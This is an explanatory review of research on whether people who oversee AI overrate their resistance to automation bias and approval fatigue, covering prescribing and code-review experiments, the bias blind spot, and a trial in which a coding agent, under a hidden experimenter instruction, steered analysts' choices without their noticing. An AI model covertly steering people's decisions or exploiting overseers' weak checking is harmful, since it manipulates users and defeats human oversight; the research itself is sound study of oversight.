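# Do people who oversee AI overrate their own resistance to automation bias and fatigue?

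## What would show that an overseer overrates their own resistance?

Companies and regulators rely heavily on human oversight of artificial intelligence, in which people watch, check, correct or stop what an AI system does. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a main safeguard against the risks of AI and expects overseers to stay alert to their own tendency to rely on the system too much. This assumes some self-knowledge, because people who believe they are hard to mislead have little reason to slow down, ask for a second reader or stop for the day.

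Here, an overseer is anyone whose job is to check, approve or correct what an AI system produces or does. Many experiments have shown that overseers check less well under some conditions. To find out whether overseers also misjudge how much worse they get, researchers need to compare a person's own estimate of the decline with a measurement of it.

### What overseers do

Prescribing software often alerts doctors when an order looks dangerous. The doctor is still responsible for the prescription, and so has to notice when an alert is wrong or missing. The 2017 experiment *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* compared prescribing with and without such alerts. Correct alerts cut errors by 58.8%, while incorrect ones raised them by 86.6%. These alerts were of an older type, but *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial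 with a similar result for a large language model. Physicians' diagnostic reasoning followed the model even when it was wrong.

Code review is the most common case in recent research. A programmer asks a coding agent (an AI system that plans and carries out several steps by itself) for a piece of software, then reads it, tests it and accepts it or sends it back. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six such tasks each. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a silent defect, meaning it was wrong but passed the automatic checks supplied with the task. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that those checks covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects.

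Other overseers approve or refuse an agent's commands before it runs them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test with 1,053 paid testers in which one permission request per session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic published the figure while launching an automated replacement for these requests, and the testers might have taken more care if they had been working on their own projects. Overseers do more than answer permission requests, though. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, and found that they also set limits in advance and review the work afterwards, with more or less scrutiny depending on trust, time pressure and the stakes.

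### How checking goes wrong

Automation bias is the habit of giving a machine's output too much weight relative to other evidence or one's own judgement. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) divides the resulting errors into two kinds. People make commission errors when they follow wrong advice, such as dropping a safe drug because of a false alert, and omission errors when they miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm. In the prescribing experiment, participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors when their software gave no alert than when they had no software.

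Automation bias varies with the task and the person. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels that an AI had suggested. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort, and people who thought well of AI also corrected fewer.

Researchers often use the broader word overreliance for accepting AI output that is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines underreliance as rejecting output that is right. Any fair test has to count both, a point that *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) makes about tests of skill with AI. An overseer who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate (the share of faulty outputs they detect) but is useless because they also reject every correct output.

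Vigilance decrement is the decline in how well people detect rare signals the longer they watch for them. It matters for AI oversight because a good system makes few mistakes, so its overseer is watching for something rare. Fatigue is broader and includes tiredness from lost sleep or a long day, so an overseer can already be fatigued at the first item of a shift.

Approval fatigue is the decline in scrutiny when a person has to approve many actions in a row. In the Anthropic test, people blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people and don't measure any one person's decline.

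The bias blind spot is the tendency to rate oneself as less biased than other people. Unlike the failures above, it is a belief, and even someone who checks an AI's work very well can hold it.

### Four ways to ask people about themselves

A *forecast* is an overseer's prediction, made before the work, of how well they will do, such as "I will catch nine in ten faults." Forecasts matter for planning because an organisation has to decide on staff and safeguards before anyone has checked anything. But a forecast can be wrong because the overseer misjudges their own attention or because they don't know how subtle the faults will be. Practice with feedback before the forecast would help distinguish these causes.

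*Monitoring* happens during the work, such as when a reviewer notices that they didn't really read the last three pages. It can prompt them to look again while there is still time. Monitoring is hard to measure because asking reviewers mid-task whether they are still paying attention may restore their attention, and in later interviews they can't report lapses they never noticed.

Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI about times when they had accepted its output without much thought. One said of busy periods, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly." Another said, "I do not think it is an awareness problem," and blamed a lack of discipline. The difference matters because someone who knowingly skips a check has checked badly but has not misjudged their own resistance.

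Overseers give a *report* after the work, so they can draw on how it went, how long it took and how hard it felt. But they can't remember a fault they never noticed. In the coding experiment, participants rated their confidence on 43 tasks where they had missed a silent defect, and in 34 of these they rated it 4 or 5 out of 5. That confidence was misplaced, but the ratings don't show what the same people would have predicted beforehand. We also can't tell whether working with an agent made their confidence less accurate, because everyone had to use one.

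People's predictions of their own performance and their ratings of it afterward are poor substitutes for each other. *But I Was So Sure!*, a 2016 experiment, found that confidence was less accurate before a decision than after it. In *Confidence–performance relationships in prospective and retrospective metacognition across local and global judgments* (Otomo and Kawachi, 2026), 26 people looked for a target among six striped patches on a screen. Confidence after the task rose and fell with each person's performance, but confidence beforehand had no detectable link to it.

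Fleming, Massoni and colleagues (2016), in *Metacognition about the past and future*, partly explain why people's forecasts of their performance can differ from their reports afterwards. In their experiment, 39 people judged which of two circles held more dots. Their confidence after a decision depended strongly on its speed and accuracy, while their forecasts followed their confidence over a longer stretch of earlier trials. Even so, people who were more confident overall in their forecasts also tended to be more confident in their reports. The task did not involve AI. People also do not always overrate themselves. In Otomo and Kawachi's experiment, for example, they rated themselves too low both beforehand and afterwards.

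A *comparison with other people* is a claim such as "I am harder to fool than my colleagues." An overseer can make it without estimating a catch rate. If more than half of a group claim to be better than its median member, some of them must be wrong. The argument is weaker when people compare themselves with the average, because most of a group can be above it. If nine overseers catch 16 faults each and a tenth catches none, the average is 14.4, and nine out of ten are better than average. One person's claim proves nothing unless everyone in the comparison is measured. Even a correct claim doesn't show that a reviewer catches most faults, since the best reviewer in an office may still miss half of them.

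A low opinion of an AI is weak evidence that a person resists it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants rated an unhelpful assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability and then followed its advice on 61% of the final trials. Such ratings also don't measure what people believe about their own resistance, so researchers have to ask about that separately.

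### Right overall, or right about which checks were good

A self-assessment can be accurate in two ways, which Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) explain in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, a comparison of human and chatbot confidence. Absolute accuracy is the match between how well people think they did and how well they did. Relative accuracy is the ability to give higher confidence to the answers that are more likely to be right. A person can have perfect absolute accuracy and no relative accuracy. *Calibration Research* gives the example of a student who correctly expects to get 85% of a test right, but feels sure of the wrong answers and doubtful about the right ones.

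Absolute accuracy helps an overseer decide whether their checking is good enough to rely on, and relative accuracy helps them decide which outputs to look at again.

The coding experiment gives some evidence of relative accuracy. Participants were about as confident when they missed a defect as when they caught one (4.12 against 4.30 in the first round of tasks). Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked differed more, averaging 3.49 when they missed the defect and 4.14 when they caught it. Of the sixteen people who caught one silent defect and missed the other, ten rated their checking as more thorough on the one they caught. So participants had some sense of when they had worked carefully, but their confidence in the result barely reflected it. These ratings are a poor measure of absolute accuracy, because no particular catch rate corresponds to a 4.

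Group averages can be a misleading measure of absolute accuracy, because overestimates and underestimates cancel out. Cash and colleagues asked 502 people to predict American football results and then estimate how many they had got right. On average, they predicted 60.6% of games correctly and estimated 58.7%, but the typical individual's estimate was off by nearly 16 percentage points.

Accurate self-judgement also does not imply a high or low opinion of oneself. *The Effect of Sleep Loss on Retrospective Metacognitive Judgements* gives the example of a tired student who expects to do badly in a test. If the lost sleep had no real effect, the student's modest forecast was wrong.

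### Separating skill from resistance

Suppose an overseer checks two equally difficult sets of 200 outputs, each containing 20 faulty ones. The overseer checks the first set alone and the second with an AI's verdict beside each output. Before starting, the overseer expects to catch 18 faults alone and 17 with the AI's verdicts, but actually catches 15 and 11.

| | Expected | Measured | Difference |
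|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate alone | 90% | 75% | 15 points too high |
| Catch rate beside the AI | 85% | 55% | 30 points too high |
| Loss caused by the AI | 5 points | 20 points | 15 points too low |

The calibration gap, the difference between what people estimate about their own performance and what a test measures, is 30 points for the work beside the AI. It would be easy to put all of it down to overrated resistance, but half was there before the AI came in. This overseer thought they were a 90% checker and is a 75% checker. The other half comes from expecting the AI to cost 5 points when it cost 20, and only that half is overrated resistance. In general:

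gap beside the AI = (expected alone − measured alone) + (measured loss − expected loss)

which here is 15 + (20 − 5) = 30. The same sum works for fatigue, with "fresh" in place of "alone" and "tired" in place of "beside the AI".

A fall in performance, however steep, cannot prove that an overseer misjudged themselves, because they may have expected it. An overseer who expected scores of 15 and 11 would lose the same 20 points to the AI but would have misjudged nothing. One who expected 18 and 14 would overrate their skill but judge their resistance exactly, because the drop they expected matches the actual drop.

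An overseer who expected 12 and 11 would be exactly right about their work beside the AI, but would underrate their skill by 15 points and overrate their resistance by the same amount. This person would appear well calibrated in a study that asked only about the work beside the AI.

Twenty faults are too few to show whether one person overrates their resistance. Someone whose true catch rate is 55% will catch between 7 and 15 of 20 faults in about 96% of batches, and this overseer caught 15 alone. A convincing result needs many more faults or many overseers. The two sets must also be equally hard, which is difficult to arrange. In the coding experiment, the share of participants who resolved a silent defect ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. The test must also count how many of the 180 sound outputs the overseer rejects, because otherwise an overseer could seem to resist the AI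 by rejecting more of everything.

Most research provides only some of the data needed. The prescribing experiment measured the loss that wrong or missing alerts cause. The Anthropic test provides a catch rate for people working beside an agent but no self-estimates to compare it with, so it is evidence of weak checking but doesn't show whether the testers knew their checking was weak. Dissanayake and colleagues have self-ratings and outcomes for the same tasks, but no forecasts and no data on work without the agent. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) argues more generally that most writing on oversight is either conceptual or limited to controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks.

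*The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) does fill in all four cells, but for a different quantity, the time a chatbot saves on simple tasks. People expected to need 99 seconds alone and 43.3 with the AI, but the real times were 93.7 and 86.2. The expected saving was therefore 55.7 seconds and the real one 7.5. Nearly all of the error came from underestimating how long the tasks would take with the AI. But one group made the predictions and another did the tasks, so the result holds for averages and doesn't show which individuals were wrong about themselves. Saving time is also very different from catching faults, and people may well judge one more accurately than the other.

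## Why do people think they are less biased than others?

An overseer who claims to be harder to fool than their colleagues is making a very common kind of claim. In experiments since the early 2000s, people have readily agreed that various biases distort human judgement but rated themselves as less affected than others. Few of these experiments involve AI, but they suggest how an overseer could honestly look for bias in their own work and find none.

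### The original experiments

In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) gave 24 Stanford students short descriptions of eight biases, such as the self-serving bias, which is taking credit for success while blaming failure on circumstances. The descriptions used neutral words such as "effect" and "tendency". The students rated how strongly they and the average American showed each tendency, on a scale from 1 to 9. They gave themselves 5.31 on average and the average American 6.75, and they rated themselves lower on all eight biases.

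Stanford students may well be less biased than the average American, so the following year the researchers asked 30 students on the same course to compare themselves with their classmates. The gap shrank from 1.44 points to 0.80, and was statistically reliable for only four of the eight biases. The students also rated three failings that people tend to notice in themselves: procrastination, fear of public speaking and the planning fallacy (expecting to finish things sooner than you do). They rated themselves slightly worse than their classmates on these, although the difference could be due to chance.

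A survey of 76 travellers at San Francisco airport tested this contrast with more biases. Six raters had already judged how aware people eventually become of having shown each bias, and how badly it reflects on them. Travellers claimed to be less prone than other travellers, by about half a point, to the biases that people seldom notice in themselves, but not to those they do notice. They also claimed to be less prone to the embarrassing biases, but not to the harmless ones. The biases that people seldom notice were mostly the embarrassing ones, so the survey can't separate the two influences.

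Pronin and colleagues then tested whether people would admit to a bias they had just shown. They asked 91 Stanford students to compare themselves with the average Stanford student on six traits, including dependability, objectivity and selfishness. Overall, 79 of them (87%) rated themselves better than average. The researchers then told the students that 70–80% of people do this and asked how they would score on the most accurate and objective measures available. Of the 79, 24% said those scores would be less favorable than their own ratings, 63% said their ratings were accurate, and 13% thought they had been too modest.

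Some of these students were presumably right. But if about half of the 91, say 46, really were better than average, at least 33 of the 79 claims were false. Only 19 students backed down, so even if all 19 had been wrong, at least 14 others overrated themselves and stood by their ratings after reading about the error. This estimate assumes that the 91 were typical Stanford students and all meant the same thing by words like "dependable", and it can't show which students overrated themselves.

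People outside Stanford also tended to stand by their self-ratings. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, put the same question to 653 American and Canadian adults who had just rated their own biases. About 58% said their ratings were accurate, 19% thought objective measures would be less favourable and 22% thought they would be more favourable.

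In the last of the 2002 experiments, 20 pairs of students took a fake test of social intelligence. The experimenter randomly gave one member of each pair a high score and the other a low score. In 15 of the pairs, the high scorer considered the test more valid than the low scorer did. Students in these pairs thought their partner's score had influenced the partner's opinion of the test (4.30 out of 7) more than their own score had influenced theirs (3.57). Most of the difference came from the high scorers, who attributed the low scorers' complaints to disappointment with their scores but didn't think their own approval of the test needed explaining. However, no student judged a partner who had received the same score, so the students may simply have suspected bias in someone who disagreed with them.

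### How someone can look for bias and find none

*Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder* (Pronin, Gilovich and Ross, 2004) proposes that people see others as biased largely because those others disagree with them. The explanation starts from naive realism, the feeling that one sees the world as it is. If I see things as they are, then other reasonable people with the same information should agree with me. When they don't, I look for a cause in them, such as self-interest or pressure from their friends. I don't look for such a cause behind my own view because it seems to come straight from the facts.

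When people wonder whether they are biased, they usually look inward, but introspection can fail to reveal what influenced them. For example, a reviewer might approve a document that an AI has marked "no problems found". Asked whether the mark influenced her, she remembers approving the document because the figures added up and the sources existed. Those may be her real reasons. But the mark could have made her read faster before she had any reasons, and reading faster doesn't feel like bias. To detect the influence, she would have to know how carefully she would have read the document without the mark, and she can't remember that because she never read it that way.

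She judges her colleague on different evidence. She can't see his thoughts, but she can see that he approves nearly everything with that mark on it, and she knows that people tend to trust such marks. If he insists that he checked each document carefully, she gives his word less weight than her own introspection. Pronin, Gilovich and Ross call this the introspection illusion. Because she relied on introspection to judge herself, she was almost bound to conclude that she wasn't biased.

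A simpler explanation is that people like to think well of themselves. Pronin and colleagues accept that this plays a part, and suggest it works together with the lack of awareness. People who notice an embarrassing bias in themselves will try to get rid of it, and if they fail, they may decide that it is common and forgivable. The embarrassing biases they keep denying are therefore the ones they can't see. But a general wish to think well of oneself doesn't easily explain why students admitted to procrastinating at least as much as their classmates.

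An experiment on ordinary skills supports the same explanation. In *Bias Blind Spot*, Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues (2015) asked 156 people to rank themselves against others at two easy activities, using a computer mouse and copying and pasting text, and two hard ones, programming and juggling. People with a large blind spot ranked themselves higher than other participants did at the easy activities, but lower at the hard ones. They seem to have considered how well they could do each activity but not how well other people could, since self-flattery alone would have raised their rankings at all four.

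### Measuring the blind spot in individuals

Scopelliti and colleagues needed a reliable questionnaire to compare individuals. They started with 27 descriptions of biases, some taken from the 2002 surveys, and asked 172 people online to rate themselves and the average American on each, from 1 to 7. They then dropped descriptions that repeated the same bias or had little in common with the rest, which left 14. A person's score is the average number of points by which they rate the average American as more biased than themselves.

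People who rated themselves as less prone than others to one bias tended to do the same for the other biases. Scores were also stable. When 83 of the participants answered again eight days later, their two scores had a correlation of 0.80 (where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship). In five further samples totaling 661 people, the average score was 1.48 points. About 85% of people rated themselves as clearly less biased than others across the 14 items, and only one person rated themselves as clearly more biased.

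People with high blind-spot scores should make better decisions if they really are less biased, and worse ones if they are poor thinkers who don't know it. Scopelliti and colleagues gave 100 people six tests of decision-making skill, such as ignoring money already spent and applying rules consistently. None had a clear relationship with the blind spot, and the average correlation was 0.08. This is some evidence against both explanations, but a study of 100 people would fail to detect a true correlation of 0.2 about half the time.

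Findings on intelligence are mixed. Scopelliti and colleagues found almost no correlation between the size of people's blind spot and their self-reported scores on the SAT, an American university entrance test (0.10 for verbal, −0.13 for mathematics). People with a large blind spot did slightly worse on puzzles where the obvious answer is wrong. But West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012), as summarised by Mandel and colleagues, found that people who did better on such measures had slightly larger blind spots. They also tested people for actual bias, and those who claimed to be less biased than others mostly were not.

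It now looks doubtful that the disagreement arose because West and colleagues asked about errors of reasoning while Scopelliti and colleagues asked mainly about social biases. Mandel and colleagues used the 14 items from the Scopelliti scale, measured ability with a test instead of remembered SAT scores, and still found a correlation of 0.20 between ability and the blind spot. They found the same correlation in a second experiment with a different set of biases. The link is weak, but it gives no reason to expect clever people to be modest about their biases.

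### Advice and training

The blind spot may also affect how much people use advice. In another experiment by Scopelliti and colleagues, 178 people estimated the weight of 30 household objects from photographs and dimensions. After each guess, they saw another participant's estimate and could revise their own. People with a fairly small blind spot moved 22% of the way towards the advice on average, compared with 16% for people with a fairly large one.

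Discounting other people's advice looks like a handicap, since combining estimates usually improves them. The effect on AI oversight is less clear. An overseer who discounts a colleague's opinion may also discount an AI's, which would make them less likely to follow it when it is wrong. Or they may reject a second reader's warning but trust a machine because it seems objective. The experiment didn't test either possibility, because all the advice came from people.

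Scopelliti and colleagues also tested whether the blind spot makes training less effective. They gave 297 people either an irrelevant article or a short lesson about the fundamental attribution error, the habit of explaining behaviour by someone's character when the situation would explain it better. Everyone then answered nine questions that tested for the error. The lesson clearly helped people with a small or moderate blind spot. The researchers could not detect a benefit for people with blind-spot scores above 2.55, and concluded that a large blind spot may make bias harder to reduce.

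Their regression results can be read differently. Each extra point on the blind spot scale went with about 14% fewer errors among people who had read the irrelevant article, but with almost no difference among people who had taken the lesson. High scorers may therefore have gained less from training because they had fewer errors to correct. Their high opinion of themselves may even have been partly justified for this one bias.

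### Estate agents and forensic examiners

Professionals can still have this blind spot about judgements they make repeatedly in their work. Northcraft and Neale (1987) tested estate agents and students for anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to move towards a number one has just seen. Both groups toured a house and estimated its value, and the researchers varied the listing price they saw. Agents and students both gave higher estimates when the listing price was higher, but the agents denied that it had influenced them.

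The agents were wrong about whether they had used the listing price, even if using it was arguably reasonable because it tells them something useful about a house. More recently, *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability* also reports strong anchoring among professionals, with an anchoring index of 67% for estate agents. This means that if two groups of agents saw listing prices $100,000 apart, their average estimates would be about $67,000 apart.

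The estate agents' situation is closer to AI oversight than that of most subjects in this literature. A listing price, like an AI's verdict, is a suggested answer that arrives before the professional has formed a view. The study also measured how much the listing price influenced the agents and recorded whether the same group said it had influenced them. It doesn't show how wrong any one agent was about this, because researchers don't know what that agent would have said after seeing a different price.

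Forensic examiners judge evidence such as fingerprints, and their conclusions can send people to prison. Kukucka and colleagues (2017) surveyed examiners around the world. According to Mandel and colleagues, such experts see bias as a problem among other forensic experts but much less so in their own judgements. The students and travellers in the 2002 experiments saw themselves in much the same way, so neither professional training nor high stakes seem to remove the belief. But a survey of opinions does not measure how biased each examiner's work was.

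### Are people who claim to be less biased wrong?

If most members of a group say they are less biased than its median member, some of them must be wrong. This reasoning applies to a survey only if the respondents belong to the group they compare themselves with and represent it fairly. The 661 people who took the Scopelliti questionnaire compared themselves with the average American, but they were online volunteers and might not have been typical. The airport travellers compared themselves with other travellers that day, which is a better test, though it still can't show which of them were mistaken.

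The size of the gap also depends on whom people compare themselves with. On the same 14 items, people rated themselves 1.48 points less biased than "the average American" in the Scopelliti samples, but only 0.53 points less biased than "the average survey respondent" in the first Mandel experiment. The students in the first 2002 survey also rated one of their parents, and didn't claim to be less biased than that parent on any of the eight items. If the same holds at work, overseers may claim to be much less biased than "most reviewers" but no less biased than a colleague they work beside.

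Mandel and colleagues tested three explanations for the blind spot. The most charitable was that it isn't a mistake about oneself, because people with a large blind spot really are less biased. In their second experiment, 404 people rated how prone they and others were to six biases, and answered questions designed to reveal those biases. People who claimed more resistance showed less bias only for the halo effect, in which an attractive person seems better in other ways too. The researchers detected no link for the other five biases, so they rejected the charitable explanation. However, a weak link at the level of individuals would have been hard to find, because each person saw only one of two versions of a question and the bias appeared only as a difference between the two groups.

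Pronin and Kugler reported in 2007 that people relied more on their inner thoughts and motives when rating themselves, and more on how people generally behave when rating others. Mandel and colleagues also tested this and found only weak evidence of the difference. Their participants said they relied mainly on general behaviour in both cases, though slightly less when rating themselves. People who relied more on introspection for themselves than for others had slightly larger blind spots, but this accounted for only about 1% of the variation in blind spot size.

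That result counts against introspection as an explanation of why some people have larger blind spots than others. It is weaker evidence against the idea that introspection misleads nearly everyone, because a cause that affects everyone equally would not explain differences between them. The test also relied on people's own accounts of how they had reached their ratings, and according to the theory, people lack that kind of self-knowledge.

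The explanation that fared best was that the blind spot comes largely from the way researchers ask their questions. A typical item begins by telling participants that psychologists have found a certain tendency in people. When participants then rate the average person, they may sensibly repeat what they have just heard. But they can't tell from that statement whether they have the tendency themselves, so they rely on what they already believe about themselves. On this view, both answers are reasonable, and the difference between them need not mean that participants lack self-knowledge.

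Mandel and colleagues predicted that, if this explanation is right, people's ratings of others would cluster above the middle of the scale and their ratings of themselves would be more spread out. Both predictions held. In the first experiment, 74% of people rated others above the midpoint and 50% rated themselves above it. In the second, the figures were 78% and 62%.

These predictions are a weak test, however. If people believe that others are more biased than they are, more of them will rate others above the midpoint, whatever the reason for the belief. Self-ratings would also vary more under almost any theory, because participants are all rating different selves but the same average person. A stronger test would change what participants hear about people in general and see whether the gap changes. Pronin and colleagues accidentally came close to this when they changed "people" to "some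 people" in the descriptions between their first two surveys, and the gap nearly halved. But they also changed the comparison from Americans to classmates, so either change could be responsible.

The conversational explanation also fits some of the other evidence poorly. The students who took the fake test judged a particular partner, and the description they read of the self-serving tendency applied equally to student and partner. The estate agents gave a wrong account of their own appraisals without comparing themselves to anyone. So the wording of the questionnaires probably inflates the blind spot, perhaps by a lot, but people can also be wrong about what has influenced them without such wording.

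### Would people have a blind spot for automation bias?

The 2002 surveys, the 14-item scale and the Mandel experiments cover many kinds of error, but not automation bias. There seems to be no published study in which people rated their own automation bias against other people's in this format, although one would be easy to run. Researchers could describe the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without checking it properly, then ask overseers how strongly they and their average colleague show it.

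Some of the biases already studied resemble automation bias in that they involve giving too much weight to an outside suggestion. One is the bandwagon effect, which is believing or doing something because many others do. It showed the largest gap in the first Scopelliti sample, where people rated the average American at 5.73 and themselves at 3.60. Another is anchoring, which participants in the second Mandel experiment rated themselves as less prone to than others (3.93 against 4.46). People probably wouldn't freely admit to this weakness when the suggestion came from a machine either, but nobody has tested this, and a machine differs from a crowd or a listing price.

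The closest research involving AI is about a different kind of bias, the possible influence of factors such as race, gender or age on decisions. In *People See More of Their Biases in Algorithms*, Celiktutan, Cadario and Morewedge (2024) found that people saw more bias in the decisions of an algorithm trained on their own decisions than in their own decisions, even when the two sets were identical. They saw about as much bias in the algorithm's decisions as in other people's. They were also more willing to correct decisions when they believed an algorithm had made them.

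This fits the introspection account well. When people's own decisions are attributed to an algorithm, they can no longer excuse them by remembering their good intentions, and have to judge them by the pattern they form. It also suggests that overseers may readily find fault with a machine. But an overseer could be good at spotting prejudice in a machine's decisions and still badly overrate their ability to notice when the machine has swayed their own decisions.

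People in the airport survey admitted to failings that they eventually notice and denied the ones that they don't. Automation bias includes both kinds. An overseer who is busy and approves an output without reading it knows what they have done, and may admit it as freely as a procrastinator would. An overseer who reads the output, but less sceptically because it sounded confident, has no sign of the bias unless someone later finds the mistake. If Pronin and colleagues are right, overseers are likely to be fairly honest about the checks they skip and much too confident about the ones they carry out.

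## Do people know how far an AI's advice has moved them?

Introspection is a poor guide to what influenced a decision, so researchers need to measure the effect of advice separately. They can give different people different advice, see how far their decisions diverge, and compare that difference with what people say about their decisions.

### Fifty analysts and a hidden coin flip

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) introduces a randomised trial of the usual assumption that when experts hand work to an AI agent, the agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert makes the decisions that matter. In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin report the trial in full. They recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to establish whether one thing causes another. Each spent about an hour analysing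 data with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

The job concerned a fictional farming cooperative whose members could sign up for an advisory service. About 40% of them had signed up, according to a Chinese press report, 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026). The board had to decide whether to extend the service or close it, and wanted to see productivity rise by about 3–4%. But it had not said how to measure productivity, and the analysts had to settle that and three other questions themselves.

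| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield relative to operating costs |
| Method of comparison | Difference-in-differences: compare how farms that joined changed over time with how the others changed | Compare the two groups' levels directly, with statistical adjustments |
| Farms to assess | Farms that joined | All member farms |
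| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Farms that produce more count for more |

A competent analyst could defend either option in each row. Yield per hectare, for instance, makes a service look better than it is if farmers grow more by spending more, but a board might still care most about the size of the harvest. Each choice could change the estimated benefit by several percentage points, enough to move it across the board's threshold. At the end, the analysts recommended extending the service, closing it or running it for a trial year.

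For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip picked the option that the agent would favour. The agent received this choice in a hidden instruction, according to KIberblick's German press report *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026). The instruction also required the agent to stay honest, leave the data unaltered and switch to the other option if the data clearly supported it. The analysts did not know that the agent had been assigned a side.

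### How the coin flip isolates influence

The coin flip lets us tell whether the agent changed the analysts' choices. About half the analysts get an agent that favours yield per hectare and the other half get one that favours yield relative to costs, so the two groups differ only by chance in their training, tastes and earlier opinions. If they then choose very differently, the agent is the reason. If the agent had always favoured yield per hectare and 86% of the analysts had used that measure, we would learn very little, because most of them might have preferred it anyway.

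Analysts did choose very differently depending on which option the agent favoured. On average, they were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. They sided with the agent in 86% of their choices across the four analytical decisions, compared with the 50% expected by chance if the agent had no influence.

These two figures describe the same result. Imagine 100 decisions, of which the agent settles 72 and the analyst's own preference settles 28. The coin will happen to land on the analyst's own preference in about 14 of those 28, so the analyst and the agent end up agreeing on 72 + 14 = 86. In general:

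effect of the agent = 2 × (share of decisions that match the agent) − 100%

The formula gives 2 × 86 − 100 = 72. This is the percentage of decisions that the agent's advice settled, assuming nobody picked an option because the agent opposed it. On that assumption, in about 14 of every 100 decisions the analyst "followed" the agent but would have chosen the same option without it.

We can't tell from the calculation which decisions those were. An analyst who ignored the agent would still have a 1 in 16 chance of matching all four coin flips. The trial therefore measures the agent's influence on the group very well, but it can hardly measure its influence on any one analyst. This limits what the trial can show about whether individual analysts know how far they were moved.

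Randomisation is especially useful here because agents tend to favour certain options. KIberblick reports that when Herdağdelen and colleagues ran the agent without an assigned side, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. In ordinary work, nearly everyone using that agent would therefore get the same advice, and nobody could tell from their agreement whether the advice had swayed them or matched what they already thought.

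### Analysts who already had a view

Analysts who had taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent then disagreed with them. People sometimes change their minds without any push, so the right comparison is with analysts whose agent agreed with them. Those analysts switched about 7% of the time, 53 percentage points less.

These cases were a minority, since the agent stated its side first on 77% of decisions, according to KIberblick. With 50 analysts making four decisions each, that leaves about 46 on which the analyst could have spoken first, and the coin flip would have put the agent on the opposite side in about half of those. So the 60% figure probably comes from about two dozen decisions. It is still striking, because people who commit before hearing advice presumably hold firmer views than people who wait.

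On 39% of decisions, analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Many of them probably had no opinion yet when the agent gave its own. This makes the agent's influence harder to notice, because an analyst who never considered another method has no change of mind to remember, only a choice that seemed sensible.

The agent's influence was also much less visible in the final recommendation, where its assigned side had a direct effect of 17 points that was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). Yet in an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or close the service from the four earlier coin flips alone, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. By the time the analysts made a recommendation, their earlier choices had already pushed the estimate above or below the board's threshold.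 An analyst who considered only whether the agent had talked them into the recommendation could therefore honestly say it had not.

Some analysts may also have recommended a policy because the agent favoured it, even though their own estimate did not support it. The estimated effect was 23 points, but this too could be due to chance (p = 0.110).

### Did expertise make a difference?

Experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence, according to another Chinese press report, IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026). But the trial was poorly suited to finding such differences, because it had only 50 participants and 90% of them rated themselves as proficient or expert, leaving almost no self-described novices for comparison. All of them had passed a test of causal inference but were new to farming. A specialist in agricultural economics might have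 arrived with firmer views on how to measure productivity.

The results of a smaller experiment are more encouraging. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Iqbal (2026) describes 20 professionals who thought aloud while doing a data-science hiring test with an agent. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts were more willing to leave parts unfinished so that they could break the problem down and scrutinise the agent's work.

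The two results are compatible. Scrutiny can reveal that a solution is invalid, but both options in the Anthropic trial were valid. An analyst could therefore examine the agent's choice closely, find nothing wrong with it and not realize that they would have chosen differently alone. As KIberblick points out, a review that looks only for mistakes will not detect this kind of influence.

The trial also included 11 analysts who worked without the agent. Their median time was 90 minutes, against 65 for those who used it, and 55% of their analyses (6 of 11) had serious flaws in method or code, against 6% (3 of 50). According to 新智元, these 11 had chosen to work without AI, so they may have differed from the others in skill or habits, and the gap is weak evidence that the agent improved quality. But if the agent caused even part of the gap, analysts had good reason to let it handle the technical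 work. If they made a mistake, it was to defer to the agent just as much on questions where its opinion was as likely to go one way as the other.

Herdağdelen and colleagues publicly registered their analysis plan, but only after the first 17 participants had started. Registering a plan in advance stops researchers from trying several analyses and reporting the most impressive. The late registration matters little for the 72-point effect, which almost any reasonable analysis would find. It could have mattered for the borderline results, but they reported those as non-significant. A bigger reservation is that they told the agent to take a side. An agent without that instruction might present its preference less firmly and sway people less.

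### What the analysts said afterwards

When the analysts explained their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer, and 52% rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. None of them guessed that the agent's positions had been fixed in advance. Analysts who had followed the agent every time were as sure of their recommendation as the others.

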